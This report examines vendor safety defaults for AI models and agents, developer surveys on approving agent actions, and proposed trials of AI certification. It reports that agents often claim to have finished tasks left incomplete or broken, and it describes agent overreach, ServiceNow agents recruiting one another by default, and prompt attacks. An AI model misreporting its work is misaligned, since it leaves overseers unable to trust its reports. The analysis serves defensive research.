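| Google's Gemini API (Gemini 2.5 and later) | The adjustable filters are off, but core protections stay on | Switch on filters for each kind of harm |
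| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm are on, with the threshold at medium severity | Change any of the filters |
| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail checks the text | Create a guardrail and apply it to requests |

Microsoft filters both what users type and what the model writes. By default, it also checks for users' attempts to get the model to break its rules, and for copyrighted text and code in the output. Microsoft trained and tested the four main filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Polish isn't one of the eight languages, so a hospital with Polish-speaking patients would have to test the filters itself.

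AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that customers on Amazon's platform create a "guardrail", choose what it should block and name it in their requests to a model. If a developer forgets to include the guardrail in a request, it isn't applied. A guardrail can block insults, violence and prompt attacks, and mask personal details such as addresses.

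AWS partly fixed that problem in April 2026. An administrator can now impose one guardrail on every model request across a company, and individual teams can't modify it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. AWS similarly offered an account-wide block on public access to storage buckets in 2018, years before it turned the block on by default for all new buckets. The administrator still has to know the guardrail feature exists, and AWS charges for the checks.

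### How Google turned off Gemini's filters

Gemini's filters rate how likely a text is to be harmful, from negligible to high, in categories such as harassment and dangerous content. They originally blocked anything rated medium or high unless the developer chose otherwise. Google's *Understand and use safety settings*, an older guide for app developers, still describes this default.

When Google released two new versions of Gemini 1.5 on 24 September 2024, it announced that the safety filters would no longer apply to these models by default. The announcement, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024), put this last in its opening list of changes, after a price cut, higher usage limits and faster responses. Willison, a well-known software developer and blogger, called the new default "a welcome change".

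For a time, the default for newer models was "Block none", which let everything through but still returned the ratings, so a developer could log them or build a custom check. Google's *Safety settings* now lists the default for Gemini 2.5 and later as "Off", which also lets everything through. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, Gemini returns no ratings under "Off", so a developer who keeps the default has no record of what the filter would have caught.

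Developers can't turn off Google's core protections, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google also blocks responses that risk exposing sensitive personal data, and gives bank account and national ID numbers as examples. This block may not cover a list of a shop's customers and their orders.

Google's explanation for leaving the filters off has changed. In 2024 it wanted developers to choose the configuration that suited them. In February 2025, Ahmed and Iyer warned in *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* that filters sometimes block harmless text, which is especially disruptive in a conversation. Google now says in its documentation that the filters are off because of "the model's inherent safety".

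These are reasonable arguments. A filter that wrongly blocks messages annoys people for as long as it is on, whereas a museum with a private bucket only has to make its pictures public once. If newer models refuse nearly everything the filter would have caught, the filter adds little. But Google's explanations include no figures for how much harmful content gets through with the filters off. Ahmed and Iyer also recommend combining content filters with written instructions to the model, and a developer who keeps the default follows only half of that advice.

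### Do developers know the filters are off?

The best objection to Google's default is that deployers may assume they have protection they don't have. Nobody seems to have surveyed Gemini's customers about this, but Google's documentation has made that mistake easy to make.

An older version of the Gemini page, from the time of Gemini 2.0, contradicts itself. It first says that Google blocks content with a medium or higher probability of harm by default, but several paragraphs later it says that newer stable models block nothing by default. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the version of the service for larger companies, still has the same contradiction. It gives "Off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a list further down marks "block medium and above" as the default, so a developer who reads only that list would think the filter was on.

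Upgrades add to the risk. Suppose a developer built a homework helper for children in early 2024 and relied on the default filter without writing any safety settings into the code. When the developer later switched to a newer model, the filter would have disappeared, even with no other change to the code. The helper would probably still have worked normally in every test the developer thought to run.

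Google could keep its default and remove most of this danger by asking developers to choose a filter level when they set up an application. Developers would still have the freedom Google wants for them, and would know which level they had chosen.

### What agents can do at first

An AI agent needs additional controls because it can change records and run programs. Its settings determine which actions a person has to approve, what the agent can reach, whose data it can read and what the system logs.

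Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between approving a burdensome number of requests by hand and letting an AI model decide for them (cited in Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

Google also offers a tool that lets Gemini operate a computer, with safety policies that developers can disable. In June 2026 it renamed the setting for this from "safety_policy_overrides" to "disabled_safety_policies", according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. The new name makes it harder for developers to switch off a protection without realising it. Google also warned that requests for the user's confirmation may continue after a developer disables a policy, and that applications must still handle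 them.

Some limits don't require anyone to answer a question. GitHub's coding agent can save its work to a separate branch of a project's code but can't push changes directly to the default branch. A sandbox also limits damage this way if it works as described, but AWS's "Sandbox" mode originally did not.

Logging is off by default on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. When a customer turns it on, AWS records the full text of requests and responses. This creates another store of sensitive data, which is a fair reason to leave it off until a customer chooses it. But if a shop's chatbot leaks addresses before anyone has turned on logging, the shop may never find out whose addresses were leaked.

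An agent's access to company data usually depends on the accounts and roles the customer gives it. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, keeps a new agent's account and credentials disabled until the customer activates the agent. This prevents an agent from starting work unnoticed, but the customer still has to decide how much access it needs.

### The agents that ServiceNow grouped together

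ServiceNow's default did almost the opposite, connecting agents to one another without the customer asking. In 2025, AppOmni found that three conditions had to hold before one agent could recruit another, and that all three held by default. The underlying model had to support the feature, which both available models did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that a customer deployed to the same chat channel. Each agent also had to be "discoverable", which it became as soon as the customer published it.

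An administrator could therefore publish one agent to summarise support tickets and another to edit records, and connect the two without meaning to. AppOmni's researcher found that most administrators didn't know about the components that passed work between agents. AppOmni demonstrated the problem on a system it had set up and doesn't report that any customer lost data.

ServiceNow responded with new guidance but left the default in place, so customers who want to reduce the risk have to put powerful agents in separate teams. They can also use supervised mode, which makes an agent wait for a person's approval before a tool takes a sensitive action. Customers choose this mode when they set up each tool, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. A company with dozens of agents has to learn that the risk exists and then review many settings.

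Some of ServiceNow's other defaults are safer. One system-wide setting can make an agent run all its tools without supervision, even those the customer marked for approval, but it is off by default. In its advice on agent security, ServiceNow also tells customers with new systems to set up access rules in advance, because these systems deny access by default. This default helps control who can use an agent, but it doesn't stop agents in the same team from finding each other. The advice mentions only new systems, so older customers may have to tighten their rules themselves, as Amazon's older customers did for their storage buckets.

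ServiceNow handled a coding flaw in the same group of products differently. It issued patches in 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw beforehand, according to CyberScoop. Unlike new documentation, a patch protects customers who install it even if they never learn what was wrong.

### What developers say they do

Two academic surveys from late 2026 asked software developers how they supervise coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) uses 203 responses from people recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey site Prolific. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

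| What developers reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Often approve at least one kind of action without close review | 64% | Wu and colleagues |
| Require approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% | Wu and colleagues |
| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% | Wu and colleagues |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% | Wu and colleagues |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% | Salerno and colleagues |
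| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% | Salerno and colleagues |

Neither sample is representative, and people probably describe themselves as more careful than they are. Wu and colleagues also discarded nearly two thirds of their submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly to have read the questions. The low figure for logging is still striking because developers had little reason to understate it. Without logs, a company may be unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

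About 21% of developers often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely at the request, and 36% often let one connect to the internet or to outside tools in the same way. Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't compensate with more safeguards.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't reveal everything an agent did, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished program.

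Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more cautious either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey can't show cause and effect, and hearing about an incident isn't the same as taking a course, but the results suggest that a course that mainly tells developers about past incidents may not change how they respond to approval requests.

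Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. These developers may simply be more careful, or a specific change may be easier to judge than a general request for permission.

### Why people stop reading the requests

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. If an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful, a perfectly careful developer would approve 99.8% of them. Careful reading would change the answer only for the harmful requests, which would appear about once every ten working days.

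It's hard to stay alert under those conditions. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using a faster tool. Others skimmed the requests or skipped them by giving the agent blanket permission. A default that requires approval can therefore offer little protection within a week, even if it looks safe in the settings menu.

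Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action themselves, some relied on an AI reviewer, and others wrote rules beforehand. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had set most of their rules to "ask me", so they still had to make decisions during the day, and they approved most of the actions that went too far.

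Fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, which show that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for problems. That may suit a skilled developer at the screen, but it wouldn't help the shop, whose chatbot runs at night when nobody is watching.

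Limits on what an agent can reach depend less on people's attention than permission requests do. More than 80% of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant permission when an agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly bounded access. If the vendor sets such limits by default, the agent can ask for permission less often and reserve its requests for actions that would be hard to undo.

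### What security companies have counted

Scans of real systems can show how people have configured them, without relying on memory as surveys do. Many of the available scans come from cloud security vendors, which benefit when customers are worried.

Wiz, a Google-owned security company, examined configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. At least 81% of organisations used AI models that a cloud company ran for them, and at least 40% used such models for agents or automated work. At least 63% ran AI models themselves (Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026)). Wiz describes these figures as lower-bound estimates and doesn't present them as a measure of worldwide adoption, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026).

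A company that runs its own model also has to decide who can reach it over the network. These figures show how many organisations could get that wrong, but not how many have left an AI server or tool connection open to strangers. In a separate survey by Wiz, 25% of respondents didn't have a clear view of which AI services were running in their environment, so they may have had services whose settings they couldn't check.

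Tenable sells software for finding security weaknesses. Its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that AI services on AWS could take on immediately. The organisations are presumably Tenable's customers, who may differ from other companies. Such a role would make a breach much worse if one occurred, as happened at Capital One, where the firewall's role had too much access.

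An older figure concerns SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building machine learning systems. Trend Micro's *AI in the Crosshairs* cites a 2024 report that 82% of organisations using SageMaker had at least one notebook, a workspace for writing and running code, exposed to the internet. Trend Micro is another security vendor, and "at least one" makes the problem sound more common than it may be. If each notebook had a 20% chance of exposure, a company with ten of them would have an 89% chance of exposing at least one:

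1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The 20% is invented, but the example shows why counting exposed notebooks would be more useful than counting companies. The SageMaker figure also predates many current AI products. The evidence that developers approve agents' requests with little scrutiny is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many AI systems are exposed.

### Why AI settings are harder to choose than MFA

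A vendor can require multi-factor authentication from everyone because it suits nearly every organisation, but a strict content filter can stop legitimate work. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) describes a service that transcribed sessions for licensed psychologists and psychiatrists. Microsoft's filter blocked transcripts in which patients talked about harming themselves, although the clinicians had to document those statements. The same filter might be far too weak for a chatbot used by distressed teenagers.

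Content filters also can't determine whether an action is appropriate. They detect kinds of harmful text, and an instruction to refund an order or email a spreadsheet contains nothing hateful or violent. Whether the refund is legitimate depends on who asked for it and what happened to the order, and the filter doesn't have that information.

The shop's chatbot has the same problem with addresses. A Bedrock guardrail could mask every address in the chatbot's replies, which would prevent a leak but also stop customers from checking where their own parcels are going. The guardrail can recognise an address but can't tell whose it is. A permission check in front of the database can, because it compares the order with the account of the person asking. AWS can't set up this check in advance because it doesn't know how the shop stores its orders.

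This leaves vendors with a smaller but still useful set of safe defaults. They can start an agent without access to company data, keep it away from the main copy of a program, and warn customers before they switch off a protection.

### Written instructions as a default

Vendors and deployers can also steer an agent through the written instructions it starts with. Ahmed and Iyer explain that these can be more precise than a content filter, because a company can name the topics it wants to avoid, allow exceptions, and reword an instruction that makes the model too cautious. The shop could tell its chatbot never to discuss another customer's order, which a filter for hate or violence wouldn't cover.

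Instructions might also make agents report their work more honestly, and people need honest reports to supervise agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished a task when parts were missing or broken. A course could teach developers to check for this every time. A vendor could instead tell the agent from the start to list whatever it hadn't finished, which would reach developers who have never taken a course. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether such an instruction works.

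Instructions are weaker than a limit on access, because a model may not follow them. Ahmed and Iyer warn that outsiders may be able to get a model to ignore its instructions, and that complicated safety instructions can make its answers worse. The instructions also apply only where the vendor has put them. A company that builds its own agent would presumably have to write similar ones and test whether they work. Ahmed and Iyer suggest testing with sets of harmful and harmless examples, to measure both what gets through and what the system wrongly blocks.

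## How to test whether certification makes deployments safer

No vendor, auditor or academic group appears to have published a test of whether certified people build safer AI systems. Anthropic's partner network is probably large enough for such a test. A good test would have to measure running systems and compare similar firms, using data that vendors, partners and deployers mostly keep private.

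### Why counts, scores and surveys can't answer the question

Certificate counts and exam scores provide only the first two of the four levels of evidence, people reached and knowledge gained. Anthropic fairly describes its certification as "validated capability, rather than course attendance", but capable developers can still leave a system unsafe.

Surveys have a different weakness, which is that asking organisations how safe they feel may not show which ones are safer. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) compared 606 organisations that had held the UK's basic security certificate with 516 that never had. Of the certificate holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. The organisations without a certificate reported similarly high confidence and understanding, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence.

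### Why comparing certified firms with others misleads

Careful firms may certify first, as may have happened with Cyber Essentials. If 20% of certified partners' systems were unsafe, compared with 30% of other partners' systems, the exam would look effective even if 21% of the certified partners' systems had been unsafe before anyone took it.

DSIT's evaluation found signs of this problem. Certificate holders thought they would probably have adopted the same protections anyway, and the evaluators suggest they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech given the day the evaluation came out, nevertheless treats the 92% gap in insurance claims as proof that the scheme works.

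HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, makes a weaker comparison. Its *2026 Annual Trust Report* says that 99.41% of certified environments had no breach. A HITRUST infographic (2026) compares this with a survey in which more than 40% of organisations reported a breach. But an environment is only part of an organisation. An organisation with 50 environments, each with a 0.59% chance of a breach, would have about a 26% chance of at least one. HITRUST's customers may also have been safer before certification.

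Careless firms are sometimes the first to get certified. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites said about themselves and reportedly revoked only two seals in ten years. Sites certified by a somewhat stricter competitor were slightly safer than average. Anthropic's supervised exams are much harder to pass than TRUSTe's checks, but they test individuals, not firms, so a firm with a bad record can still hire people who pass.

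Researchers can reduce selection bias by following firms over time. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied a workplace safety certificate in the United States. Workplaces that sought it already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After matching similar workplaces and comparing how their injury numbers changed, they estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%. This method is far better than a simple comparison, but a workplace might seek a certificate just after hiring a good safety manager who would have reduced injuries anyway, a bias that random assignment also deals with.

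### What to measure in a running system

A trial could start with an agent's access, because researchers can compare the permissions it has with those its task needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) did this for 789 small cloud applications, using their code to identify which permissions they used. At the median, an application had nine permissions and needed one. The mean was about 680, because a single "wildcard" entry can grant hundreds at once. A trial should therefore count the systems with clearly excessive access rather than use an average, which a few wildcards would distort.

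These weren't AI agents, but *MAP* (2026) applies a similar method to 272 public projects that connect agents to databases. It compares the access each project's setup instructions request with the operations in its code. A tool that only reads sales figures, for example, shouldn't request permission to change them. Researchers can make this comparison without customers' help, but it doesn't show what access customers actually granted.

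Checking an agent's list of permissions also misses some overreach. *SkillScope* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent, and found that the excessive behaviour came mainly from the written instructions. A trial would have to test the agent's behaviour as well as its permissions.

| Outcome | What to record | Who holds the data | Main barrier |
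|---|---|---|---|
| Excess access | Whether the agent can reach data or actions its task doesn't need | Deployer, cloud platform | The records would help an attacker |
| Tests before launch | Whether anyone attacked the system before launch, and which version | Partner, deployer | Client contracts may forbid sharing the results |
| Logging | Whether it is on | Deployer, cloud platform | Customers must agree to this use of their data |
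| Repair time | Days from the report of a fault to a working fix | Deployer, whoever reported it | Outsiders need permission to look for faults |
| Incidents | How many, and how serious | Deployer, sometimes its insurer | Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity |

Logging is the easiest outcome to measure, because a cloud platform can check whether it is turned on without reading customers' messages. Incidents matter most but are too rare to be the main outcome. If 2% of deployments had an incident each year and certification cut this to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 deployments in each group to detect the difference reliably, even before allowing for similarities between deployments in the same firm. DSIT's evaluators avoided counting attacks partly because organisations may not want to disclose them.

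Someone would also have to link records held by different organizations. Anthropic has the records of who passed the exam, the partner has the records of which of those people built the shop's chatbot, and the shop and its cloud platform have the records of how the chatbot is configured. AWS holds more of this information than Anthropic does, because it certifies developers and also runs the platform many of them build on. For each firm, an independent research group could receive a code number, the certification date and a yes or no for each outcome, without customers' names.

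Anthropic could add a measure of safety to the quarterly check of partners' standing that it describes in *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026).

### How many firms a trial would need

Suppose 30% of deployments have an unsafe configuration, meaning that the agent can reach data it doesn't need or that nobody has switched on logging. Certification reduces this to 25%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If every deployment were independent, each group would need:

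(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Deployments by the same firm aren't independent, because its developers share code, habits and managers. Statisticians measure this with an intra-firm correlation, which is 0 if a firm's deployments are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.1 and 20 deployments per firm, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

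1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

Each group then needs about 3,630 deployments, or 182 firms, for a total of 364 firms. Nobody has published the correlation for AI deployments, so a small pilot should estimate it first.

In August 2026, CRN reported nearly 2,000 partner companies with certified staff, so the trial would need about 18% of that number. But many partners won't have 20 deployments. The next table shows how many firms the trial would need if each had the minimum number of live customers for its tier of Anthropic's network and one deployment per customer.

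| Deployments per firm | Anthropic tier with this minimum | Firms needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Select | About 1,380 |
| 15 | Preferred | About 400 |
| 20 | None | 364 |
| 100 | Global Premier | About 270 |

Beyond about 20 deployments per firm, studying more of them adds little. Even with thousands per firm, the trial would need about 125 firms in each group.

Researchers need a comparison group of firms without the certification they are testing. They could recruit from the roughly 40,000 registered partners that haven't certified their staff, though many of these may have few live customers, or they could test the next new certification on firms that already hold the older ones.

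### Drawing lots for places on a course

When a course has more applicants than places, the vendor can draw lots to decide who goes first. Anthropic's oversubscribed certification event in Bengaluru would have been a good opportunity to do this. It would be best to draw lots among firms rather than individual developers, because a certified developer may pass on what they learned to colleagues who are still waiting. Researchers would then compare the systems that the two groups of firms launched over the next six months.

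Evaluators should count every firm that was offered an early place, including those whose staff failed or never came. Otherwise the most diligent firms would end up in the certified group, and their diligence could be mistaken for an effect of certification. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem when they couldn't tell whether finishing a phishing exercise helped people or whether careful people were more likely to finish it.

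Some firms on the waiting list will find another way to take the exam. If 80% of the early firms and 30% of the waiting firms certify their staff, a true effect of 5 percentage points will appear as a difference of 2.5 points between the groups, and the trial will need about four times as many firms as it would if every early firm and no waiting firm certified. Limiting exam places during the trial would help, but partners wouldn't like it.

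A controlled test would be easier to run at Anthropic's Claude Frontier Academy because it admits engineers in cohorts. If organisations nominate more qualified engineers than it can take, Anthropic could choose each cohort by lottery. But because the academy is an intensive programme for experienced engineers, the result wouldn't show whether a multiple-choice exam works.

Fewer unsafe systems among the early firms would support the people who trust vendor training. If there were no difference, the course might have left out important risks, as critics of vendors suspect, or developers might have learned about the risks and done nothing. A third group taking a course written by outsiders would help to separate these explanations. If only the outside course reduced the number of unsafe systems, that would strongly support the critics.

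### Certifying partner firms in stages

Large firms can't certify everyone at once. Wipro, for example, has given itself 18 months to certify 10,000 people. Anthropic could assign firms at random to four waves and open the exam to one wave each quarter, while an independent team checked every firm's new deployments throughout.

Each quarter, the team would compare firms that had certified their staff with those still waiting to do so. If Anthropic released a safer model in the spring, it would affect both groups, so the team wouldn't mistake its effect for the exam's. The number of firms needed would depend on how much their habits change from one quarter to the next, so the figure of 364 is only a rough guide here.

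Every firm would eventually get the certification, which should make this design easier to accept. But firms in the last wave would wait nine months and might lose business to certified competitors. Anthropic normally promotes firms on 1 January and 1 July, and it could give waiting firms provisional credit so that the trial didn't keep them out of a higher tier.

The same trial could test outside standards. In half of the firms, chosen at random, an independent tester would attack each new system and report the results to the client. If safety improved after certification whether or not a firm had a tester, that would be evidence for vendor training. If it improved only in firms with a tester, the outside checks would explain the improvement.

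### Testing training and a new default together

The most informative trial would divide firms into four groups, which would get the training, a safer default setting, both or neither. The vendor would have to cooperate, because only it can give customers different defaults. AWS, for instance, could switch on logging and the input check for Bedrock agents in new projects at half of the firms.

To measure the main outcome, a tester could log in to the shop's chatbot as one customer and ask for another customer's order. The outcome shouldn't be the setting that the vendor changed, because changing the default would then succeed automatically. The invented results below show how to read such a trial.

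| Unsafe systems with neither | With training only | With the default only | With both | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 29% | 19% | Trust vendor training |
| 30% | 29% | 15% | 15% | Rely on safe defaults |
| 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | Training and defaults together |
| 30% | 30% | 29% | 30% | Neither, so outside checks deserve a trial |

In this design, half of all the firms get the training and half get the default, so the same 364 firms could test both. Testing whether the default makes training more or less useful would take about four times as many firms, or roughly 1,460, to detect an effect of the same size.

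If testers find a serious leak in any group, they have to tell the deployer, even though the repair will make that group look safer. They should therefore record the result before reporting the leak, and they can then measure how long the repair takes.

### Existing trials and the access a new one would need

Researchers have already run trials on this scale to study productivity. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial in which Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave some workers access to Copilot and tracked more than 7,000 people using data from Microsoft's own products. Microsoft could organise a similar trial of safety training, although it would need more firms if it randomised whole firms rather than individual workers.

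*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 startups, more than the 364 firms calculated above. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received technical training and access to AI models, and a random group also saw case studies of how other companies had reorganised around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Without hiring any technical staff, one startup built a system that checked compliance and priced bids. The trial could also have measured safety by testing whether outsiders could trick systems like that one.

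Yan's simulated experiment with permission rules, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), shows that researchers can compare safety settings directly, though it didn't test training.

In a trial of certification, an independent team would need to do the random assignment itself, publish its definition of an unsafe system before seeing any data, and have deployers' permission to inspect and attack their systems. It would also need the right to publish without the vendor's approval, since a vendor that sells more through certified partners has a reason to suppress a bad result. Viswanathan and colleagues got certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers and could match them to injury data collected by the US government. AI researchers have no comparable official record of what goes wrong at each company, so they would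 have to collect the outcomes themselves.
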